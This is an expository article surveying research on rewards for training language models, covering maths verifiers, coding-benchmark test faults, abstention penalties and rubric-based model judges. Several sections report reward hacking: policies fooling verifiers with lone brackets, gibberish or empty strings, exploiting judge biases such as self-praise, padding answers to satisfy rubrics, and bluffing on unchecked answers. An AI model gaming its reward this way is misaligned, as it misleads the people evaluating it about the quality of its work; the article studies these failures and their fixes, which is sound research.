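In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of three widely used maths checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 answers from four language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer by whether it agreed with the reference answer. Two people relabelled 1,000 answers, and their labels nearly always matched GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.93). These labels would not reveal a mistake in the reference answer.

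The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer. On answers from one of the strongest models, their precision was about 99% or higher on all four maths datasets. Their recall, shown in the table as a percentage, was much lower. The last column covers WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset of questions from physics, finance and other fields.

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
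|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| veRL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% on maths. That figure matches veRL's checker, which mostly compares text strings. The other two checkers interpret mathematical notation and average 92% and 93%, so better code recovers about half of the correct maths answers that veRL's checker rejects, but it helps much less on general science.

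One rejected answer was 45° where the reference was π/4. In another case, the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4", and the model wrote out the formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A programmer could add a rule for each case, but some rules would have to depend on the question. For example, 45° and π/4 are equivalent only if the question asks for an angle.

Recall was lower for stronger models. Math-Verify accepted an average of 92% of the right answers from the two models that reason at length, and a larger share from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems: only strong models solve them, and the rules often misjudge their answers. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more right answers as the policy improves.

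The near-perfect precision also depends on the outputs in the test. Math-Verify had a precision of only 80% on the outputs that Ray designed to expose bugs.

GRPO can penalize a right answer that the rule marks wrong. Suppose the rule accepts only π/4, and two of four outputs give π/4, one gives 45° and one is wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so training penalizes the right answer in degrees as much as the wrong one. This is mostly harmless if the policy learns to answer in radians. But if every right output gives 45°, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from a problem it can solve.

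### A second opinion on rejected answers

Huang and colleagues tried to recover correct answers that rules had rejected by using a hybrid verifier. Math-Verify checks each answer first, and any answer it accepts earns the reward. A small language model then compares each rejected answer with the reference answer and can reverse the rejection.

They first used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a verifier, without special training for the task. On the four maths datasets, it raised average recall from about 93% to 96% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.0%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using either the rules alone or a hybrid. The table gives the best average score in each run. The first two columns use the same six maths benchmarks, and the third uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

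| Reward | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the researchers' fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

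The untrained model raised the average from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by 25.7%. Training longer on the rules alone did not close the gap. The scores have no margins of error, so a 2.3-point gain in one run is only modest evidence. However, general-verifier, a model that another group fine-tuned to check answers, also beat the rules on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on general science, where Math-Verify had rejected more than half of the right answers.

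### The more accurate verifier failed

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had it judge thousands of ordinary answers, kept the judgments that matched GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of these. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, so it should have been a better second checker than the original.

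The policy hacked the verifier. After about 450 training steps on DeepscaleR, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as equal to the reference. The benchmark average peaked at 55.6, barely above the score with rules alone, and then collapsed. The reward also diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 steps on general science, and on both datasets even the best score was below that of the rules.

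The accuracy test had not revealed this because it used ordinary answers, which rarely consist of just one bracket. The fine-tuning data also came from ordinary answers.

The rules could not prevent the hacking either. A hybrid accepts an answer if the program or the model accepts it, so Math-Verify's high precision does not limit the model's false positives. Math-Verify rejects nearly every wrong answer, including the gibberish, but the hybrid then sends those answers to the model.

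The researchers then tested verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. Their fine-tuned model accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time, up from 23.6% before fine-tuning. It accepted answers with a misleading opening, such as a claim to know that the answer is correct, 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. But its acceptance of gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. The comparison is imperfect because only the fine-tuned model's prompt included the original question.

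The untrained verifier had weaknesses, but nothing in the training run that used it suggested hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the weaknesses. Luck may also matter, because a policy has to write a lone bracket before the reward can reinforce it. Either way, one successful run does not show that a verifier is safe for a longer run or a better policy.

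The most robust verifiers were two versions of xVerify, which are discriminative, meaning they give a verdict directly instead of first writing out their reasoning as generative verifiers do. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted the main kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols and gibberish, at most 1.1% of the time. When it served as the second checker in a training run, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Near the end of that run, the policy scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, at least as high as in any of the other verifiers' runs on the same data.

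Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why discriminative verifiers were harder to fool than generative ones. A fake answer can steer a generative verifier's written reasoning, which a discriminative verifier doesn't produce. Training only to separate right from wrong may also teach a model to ignore irrelevant wording. But both discriminative verifiers came from one group, whose training data may explain part of the difference. A short verdict is probably not enough by itself to prevent hacking, because policies hacked the yes-or-no judge in one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed.

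Larger verifiers were usually harder to fool, but not always. The 13 kinds of fake answer fooled a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters 1.2% of the time on average, and a maths-specialised model of the same size 12.0% of the time.

### Tests that reject working code

Two OpenAI audits found the same problem in test suites. Both examined benchmarks, which measure finished models, so they do not show how such tests affect training.

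SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the model's change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained in August 2024 that the tests in the original SWE-bench were often so specific that they could reject correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500.

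The review missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description did not mention.

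One problem requires a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't name, so a working solution fails unless it happens to use the same name. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs in the algebra library SymPy. The tests cover all three bugs, including two that the description leaves out.

The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed.

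OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers flagged 200 broken tasks, and software engineers flagged 249. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was too little testing, which lets incomplete fixes pass rather than rejecting correct code. OpenAI has an interest in the results, since these benchmarks score its own models.

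If developers used such tests as a reward, the policy would learn nothing from tasks where no output ever passes. Training would also reward memorization over programming skill whenever an output passed because the model had memorized the original fix. In the first audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's later release notes.

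### Reasoning that people can read

Even a checker that judges every final answer correctly does not assess how the policy reached that answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on the language of its reasoning, and the model mixed languages within a single chain of thought. Guo and colleagues think the mixing may have occurred because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text.

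For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. They tested its effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 training steps. With it, consistency stayed stable and maths results were about the same, but coding results were slightly worse. They show the coding results only in a graph, so the exact size of the difference is unclear. They accepted the worse coding results because people prefer text they can read.

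The new language-consistency reward is also a rule that a person can inspect. Developers can often fix an omission by adding such a rule once they notice the problem, but the fix covers only what the new rule measures. For example, a muddled argument written entirely in English would still earn the full language-consistency reward.

Mixed or drifting language can also reduce accuracy. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that GRPO training moved models' reasoning back towards the language that dominated their original training data, and that performance in less common languages fell drastically.

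### Valid steps behind a right answer

An answer matcher gives full reward to the prime-number solution that wrongly includes 1 and 9 but still reaches 77. To reject it, a program would have to check the steps, which programs can do only when the steps are written in a formal language.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on such a task in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists some facts and rules and asks whether a certain statement follows from them. The policy can support a "yes" with a proof and a "no" with a list of every statement that does follow. A program can check both completely. In one set of runs, a right verdict earned a reward of 1 if its evidence was valid and 0 otherwise. On the harder version of the task, the share of the policy's "no" answers on unprovable problems that included a valid list rose from 66% to 77%.

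Most mathematical reasoning is written in ordinary language, and no program can check the steps in that form. Developers therefore have to use process reward models or translate the reasoning into formal proofs, which can introduce errors.

### When guessing pays

An answer matcher also rewards guessing more than saying "I don't know." Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing earns more on average whenever the policy has any chance of being right.

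Now suppose a wrong answer costs λ. The guess earns 0.2 − 0.8λ on average, which is zero at λ = 0.25. At λ = 1, it averages −0.6, so "I don't know" is better. In general, a policy with probability p of being right does better by answering only if

p − (1 − p)λ > 0, or equivalently p > λ/(1 + λ)

The rule comes from work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and co-workers, whom Bottman and Oblomkov cite, applied it to language models in 2025.

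Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether training follows the rule by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so answering should be worthwhile on average when λ is below 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The table gives the results on held-out problems after 100 training steps, with two runs at the smallest and largest penalties.

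| Penalty λ | Accuracy at which answering pays | Share of problems the policy declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1%, 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

At λ = 2.93, the policy started below the accuracy at which answering earns more reward than abstaining, but it kept answering because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. At λ = 9.38, its accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering. The paper's title refers to this race between improving and giving up. A developer who sets the penalty from the model's accuracy before training is relying on a figure that changes during training.

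Ideally, the policy would answer the problems it can solve and decline the rest. The penalty moved it only slightly in that direction and mostly changed how often it answered overall. At λ = 2.93, the policy declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others. At λ = 9.38, it declined even the problems it had solved every time.

Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Song and co-workers, who found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to training and rewarding refusal only on them restored the refusals. This works because the developers know which problems have no answer.

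Damani and co-workers had the model state its confidence and added a Brier score to the reward. The score penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that is right 20% of the time loses 0.8 on average if it claims certainty. If it states 20%, it loses 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, the smallest possible average loss. Developers do not have to choose a penalty to suit the policy's accuracy.

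### Claims that no test can confirm

Sometimes a program can check one answer to a yes-or-no question but not the other. If a model reviewing code calls it buggy, it can give an input on which the code fails, and a program can check the claim by running the code on that input. If the model calls the code correct, passing tests cannot prove that it has no bugs.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied a reward that gives b for answering "correct", which isn't checked, and r for answering "buggy" with a working counterexample. If the code has a bug and the policy's counterexamples work with probability p, calling the code correct earns b, while looking for the bug earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is that the policy will keep reporting bugs if pr/b is above 1 and otherwise learn to bluff by calling everything correct. The reward for "I don't know" has the same structure, because adding λ to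 each of its values makes b = λ and r = 1 + λ.

This was tested on Datalog, code and GSM8K problems. Whenever pr/b was above 1, the policy showed no lasting collapse into the unchecked answer. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter coding model after 100 steps, from one run at each ratio. Before training, the model recognised 66% of the buggy programs and 80% of the correct ones.

| pr/b | Buggy programs it called buggy | Correct programs it called correct |
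|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, after a fall to 0% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

Raising the reward for bug reports helps only up to a point. The same network classifies buggy and correct programs, so an update that makes "buggy" more likely on buggy programs also makes it more likely on correct ones. At a ratio of 3, the policy labeled more than half of the correct programs buggy. The reverse happens early in training, when updates on correct programs also make "correct" more likely on buggy ones, which explains the temporary fall at a ratio of 1.25.

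A control experiment on Datalog tested the effect of checking the evidence by comparing two rewards on problems where the statement did not follow. One rewarded a "no" only if its evidence was valid. The other ignored the evidence and rewarded "no" at random, as often as the starting model's evidence had been valid, so both gave the same average reward at the start. With pr/b at 0.95, all four policies trained with the real checker at first gave fewer right "no" answers, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four trained with the random reward ended at 1% or less. Only the real checker gave more reward as the evidence improved, so only the policies trained with it could raise p enough to make "no" the better answer.

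The collapsed policies still had the information they needed. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to tell whether a statement followed from the facts. In ten collapsed policies from the easier Datalog task, the classifier's scores still separated statements that followed from those that didn't well, even though the policies answered "yes" to nearly all of them.

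## How can tasks without a checkable answer be rewarded?

No program can decide whether an explanation is clear or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. A policy trained only with programmatic rewards can therefore become excellent at maths but remain a mediocre assistant, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. The table compares that model with DeepSeek-R1 and three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1 to Dev3, using published scores from Guo and colleagues.

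| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero nearly matches R1 on AIME but trails it by 63 points on AlpacaEval and 37 on IF-Eval. R1 also learned from examples that R1-Zero never saw, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the reward alone. Dev1, which had supervised training on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning but no reinforcement learning, scored twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval. Dev3 came after a second round of supervised training, which included writing and other non-reasoning tasks.

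The step from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest to testing programmatic rewards alone, because it consisted of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. The AIME score rose by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score by 5.7, while the Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8. The IF-Eval gap probably exists simply because DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning problems. It could have rewarded tasks like those in IF-Eval too, since programs score that test by checking requirements such as a word limit.

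The last stage of R1's training, which added the learned helpfulness reward to the programmatic ones, raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. But model judges score both tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had judged the preference pairs for the helpfulness reward using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the gains don't show whether R1 became more helpful to people or only better at scoring well with model judges.

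### Do skills from checkable tasks carry over?

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and the training prompts separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model several times, always with PPO and 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier or from a learned reward model that never saw the reference answers.

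| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer matcher | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

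Training on maths with an answer matcher made the model much better at conversation, though a base model has had little practice at answering requests, so large gains are easy. The verifier runs still reached only 30 to 35 on AlpacaEval, about half the chat run's score. More checkable data may not close that gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained with the same model verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3.

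Skills carried over better from chat to maths than the reverse. The chat run matched the maths run on MATH500 without using reference answers, and did worse only on the hardest problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode some aspects of correctness.

The prompts mattered at least as much as the reward. Replacing the matcher with the reward model on maths prompts added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and then switching from maths to chat prompts added another 26.9. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so the researchers could not test the matcher on them.

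A language model judged the conversations. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them instead, the chat run's AlpacaEval lead over the maths run shrank from 31 points to 13, but the ranking stayed the same. The chat run also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. No people rated the answers. The runs lasted only 60 batches, so they are weak evidence of how the reward model would affect a policy in longer training.

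Whether maths training helps with other tasks also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which compared over 20 open models, reports a more optimistic result. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their maths skills to other tasks better than models trained by imitation. Both results can hold, because a model trained by reinforcement learning can get worse at other tasks, but by less than one trained by imitation.

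Cheng and colleagues explain the differences by a change in which strategies a model chooses. In an idealised version of their theory, training leaves only the set S of strategies that it reinforced most, and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. If the strategies in a set M work on a new task, the probability of choosing one of them changes from π₀(M) to

π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

where π₀ is the base model's probability. Suppose the base model uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and maths training keeps A and B. If B and C work on the new task, the chance of choosing a suitable strategy falls from 50% to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. If A and B work, it rises from 80% to 100%. If only C works, it falls to zero.

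The Qwen model's answers fit this account fairly well. The average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 afterwards. However, 12.7% of its answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. These strategies could be new, or rare ones that training made more common.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

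If checkable tasks do not teach enough, developers have to reward open-ended work directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed doing this with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The table gives an invented rubric and a model judge's verdicts on two answers to a parent who writes only "My baby has a fever".

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care | 10 | Yes | No |
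| Asks the baby's age | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends fluids | 3 | No | Yes |

If s_i is 1 when the judge finds that criterion i holds and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the criterion's weight, the usual reward is

R = Σ w_i s_i / (sum of the positive weights)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The short answer earns (10 + 5)/25 = 0.6. The long one earns (5 + 4 + 3 + 3)/25 = 0.6 as well, although it omits the advice that could save the baby's life. Criteria can also have negative weights. A criterion of −10 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for young children, would cut the reward of an answer that did so from 0.6 to 0.2.

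Anyone who reads the rubric and the verdicts can see why the two answers tie, and can object to the weights. But the judge is still a network, and nobody can work out its verdicts in advance. For example, the rubric does not settle whether "see a doctor soon if she is very young" counts as urgent care. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots.

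### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge matters by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the judges' verdicts against a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

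Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Credits that only one or two members reject don't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

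The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. A better judge therefore gives the policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but not different kinds.

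Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point, so it didn't show when to stop training.

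Each setting had only one training run. The panel, like the judges, consists of language models, so it could share some of the judges' mistakes, even though its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can only reward what the rubric mentions. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

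On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's writer can list what a good answer contains but not every way an answer can mislead.

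*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also blames the addition of criteria. It describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics and scored on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which training did not use. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

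The incentive was detectable before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalised it.

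Their remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only when every criterion in it holds. In the invented rubric, the first two criteria could form an urgency group worth 15 and the other three a home-care group worth 10. The short answer would still earn 0.6, but the long one would drop to 0.4, because asking the baby's age would no longer earn anything without the urgent advice. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability p_i, a small increase in p_i raises the expected reward at the rate

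(group's share of the total weight) × (product of the other p_j in the group)

An easy criterion therefore earns little while the hard ones beside it still fail.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Asking the judge for one overall score on the whole list recovered nearly 40%, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the question-specific ones. Both scores are higher than the ordinary sum's, but 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The judge also gives only one verdict per group, so developers can no longer see which criterion failed.

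The damage depends on the subject. In creative and other writing tasks, two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the model trained with the ordinary sum over the untrained one at least 98% of the time, but in medicine both judges preferred the untrained model. Unnecessary text probably does less harm in a story than in medical advice.

### Flattery, formatting and empty answers

Judges can also reward features that appear in no rubric. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted four biases on two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge looked for a single feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a certain layout, and added 0.5 to the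 reward when it found the feature.

On the instruction-following data, the policy began to exploit the favoured words around step 116, the layout around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. It never exploited the blessings. Self-praise did the most harm. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the bias and 42.8 for the untrained model.

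In the six runs that ended in hacking, exploitation tended to begin earlier when the feature had occurred mostly in good answers during the first 60 steps. This is likely because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers, before the feature mattered much on its own. Self-praise, the most harmful bias, rarely accompanied good answers at first, so a trial run of a hundred steps would have missed it.

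Some judges accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training. The policy was writing phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them even though it had the correct answer for comparison. They then tested a range of judges on ten empty answers, including single punctuation marks and a blank space. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. These models are now old, but the large differences between them are a reason to test any new judge before using it.

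Further training removed most of this weakness. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions, which usually only announce that a solution will follow, and labelled them as wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on these and 160,000 ordinary judgments. On the same questions, it accepted none of the ten empty answers, although it accepted a lone colon 2.9% of the time on another dataset. It still agreed closely with human verdicts. As with the repaired judges described earlier, a new search might still find other strings it wrongly accepts.

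A weakness in a judge does harm only if the policy learns to exploit it. General-verifier, the fine-tuned model that beat rules alone in the hybrid maths experiments, accepted a blank space as the answer to 67% of problems from the MATH dataset. Yin and colleagues used the same verifier but added a safeguard: a program first tried to extract a final answer from the output, and the reward was −0.5 if there was none.

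### Alternatives to a judge

Developers have several other ways to reward or teach open-ended work.

| Method | Tasks it covers | What people can read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Nearly all | The preference data, but not the rule | Collecting preferences |
| Rubric with a model judge | Nearly all | The criteria and verdicts, but not the judge's rule | A rubric per prompt and a judge's verdicts on every output |
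| Recasting the task | Those that fit a quiz or game | The check on the new task | Designing the new task |
| Word overlap with a reference | Those with a good model answer | The whole rule | A reference per prompt |
| Probability of a reference | Mainly those with short answers | The formula, but not the network behind it | A reference per prompt |
| Supervised examples | Those with good examples | The examples | Writing or generating examples |
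| A different reward for each task type | All that any of the rewards covers | Depends on the task | Building and balancing several rewards |

Recasting turns an open-ended task into one with a checkable answer. *Golden Goose* (2026), which makes checkable tasks from ordinary internet text, notes that developers typically discard problems with long or open-ended solutions, such as medical diagnosis. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) shows the policy a good response and a worse one in random order and rewards it for choosing the good one. A program can check the choice exactly, but someone still has to decide which response is better, and the policy practises recognising good responses instead of writing them. The paper nevertheless reports substantial gains on open-ended tasks in preliminary experiments.

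*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns writing or summarising into a game in which the software secretly makes one player a spy. The players perform the task and then vote on who the spy is. A program can check every vote, because the software chose the spy. But the reward for the writing depends on how few votes a player attracts, which measures quality only if good writing is the best way to avoid suspicion. The policy could learn to write blandly if that works just as well.

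Another method compares the output with a reference answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes work by Chang and co-workers that used BLEU, a formula that counts the words and short phrases an output shares with a reference. Anyone can read and re-run the formula, but it can fail badly because it doesn't measure meaning. If the reference is "call emergency services now", the output "do not call emergency services now" contains the whole reference, while "ring for an ambulance immediately" shares no words with it.

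A reward based on the policy's own probabilities is less sensitive to wording. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward depends on how probable the reference answer then is under the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) takes a related approach that needs neither a separate verifier nor hand-written rules. According to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, the earlier methods of this kind, VeriFree and RLPR, were tried only on answers of about ten words. A good essay can take so many forms that the probability of one reference essay may be a poor measure of the reasoning.

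### Examples instead of rewards

Supervised training avoids reward hacking because it has no reward to raise, and it can score well. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 4-billion-parameter model that imitated published responses to rubric prompts scored 35.1 on HealthBench, compared with 31.9 for ordinary rubric training and 34.7 for the grouped version. It also did best on Arena-Hard. But its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, fell by 5 points, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell by 12.

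The quality of the examples limits the result. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen base model on 5,000 conversations from an older public dataset, its Arena-Hard score fell from 26.5 to 12.6. The examples also have to suit the model. Cheng and colleagues used maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. On tasks outside maths, their Qwen policy improved on some and got worse on others, while their Gemma policy got worse on all of them.

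DeepSeek's practice of training a model on examples and then only briefly with reinforcement learning has the same limits, because the model has to learn mostly from the examples.

### Choosing a reward for each task

Developers can use a matcher for maths and a reward model for chat in the same training run. Yin and colleagues compared this with using the reward model for both kinds of prompt, and also tried training on one kind after the other.

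| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and chat together, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Maths and chat together, matcher for maths | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Maths with the matcher, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then maths with the matcher | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Using the matcher for the maths half raised both maths scores slightly and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points. The reason for the loss is unclear. The reward model's scores and the matcher's are on different scales, so the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 in this run. A different divisor might have changed the balance between maths and chat performance.

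Training on maths first and chat second produced the best maths scores in the table and the highest Arena-Hard score. The two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others, which may account for part of their advantage. The order also mattered, because when maths came second, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 after chat training to 52.2 after maths training. The policy lost some of what it had learned from the reward model once that reward was removed.
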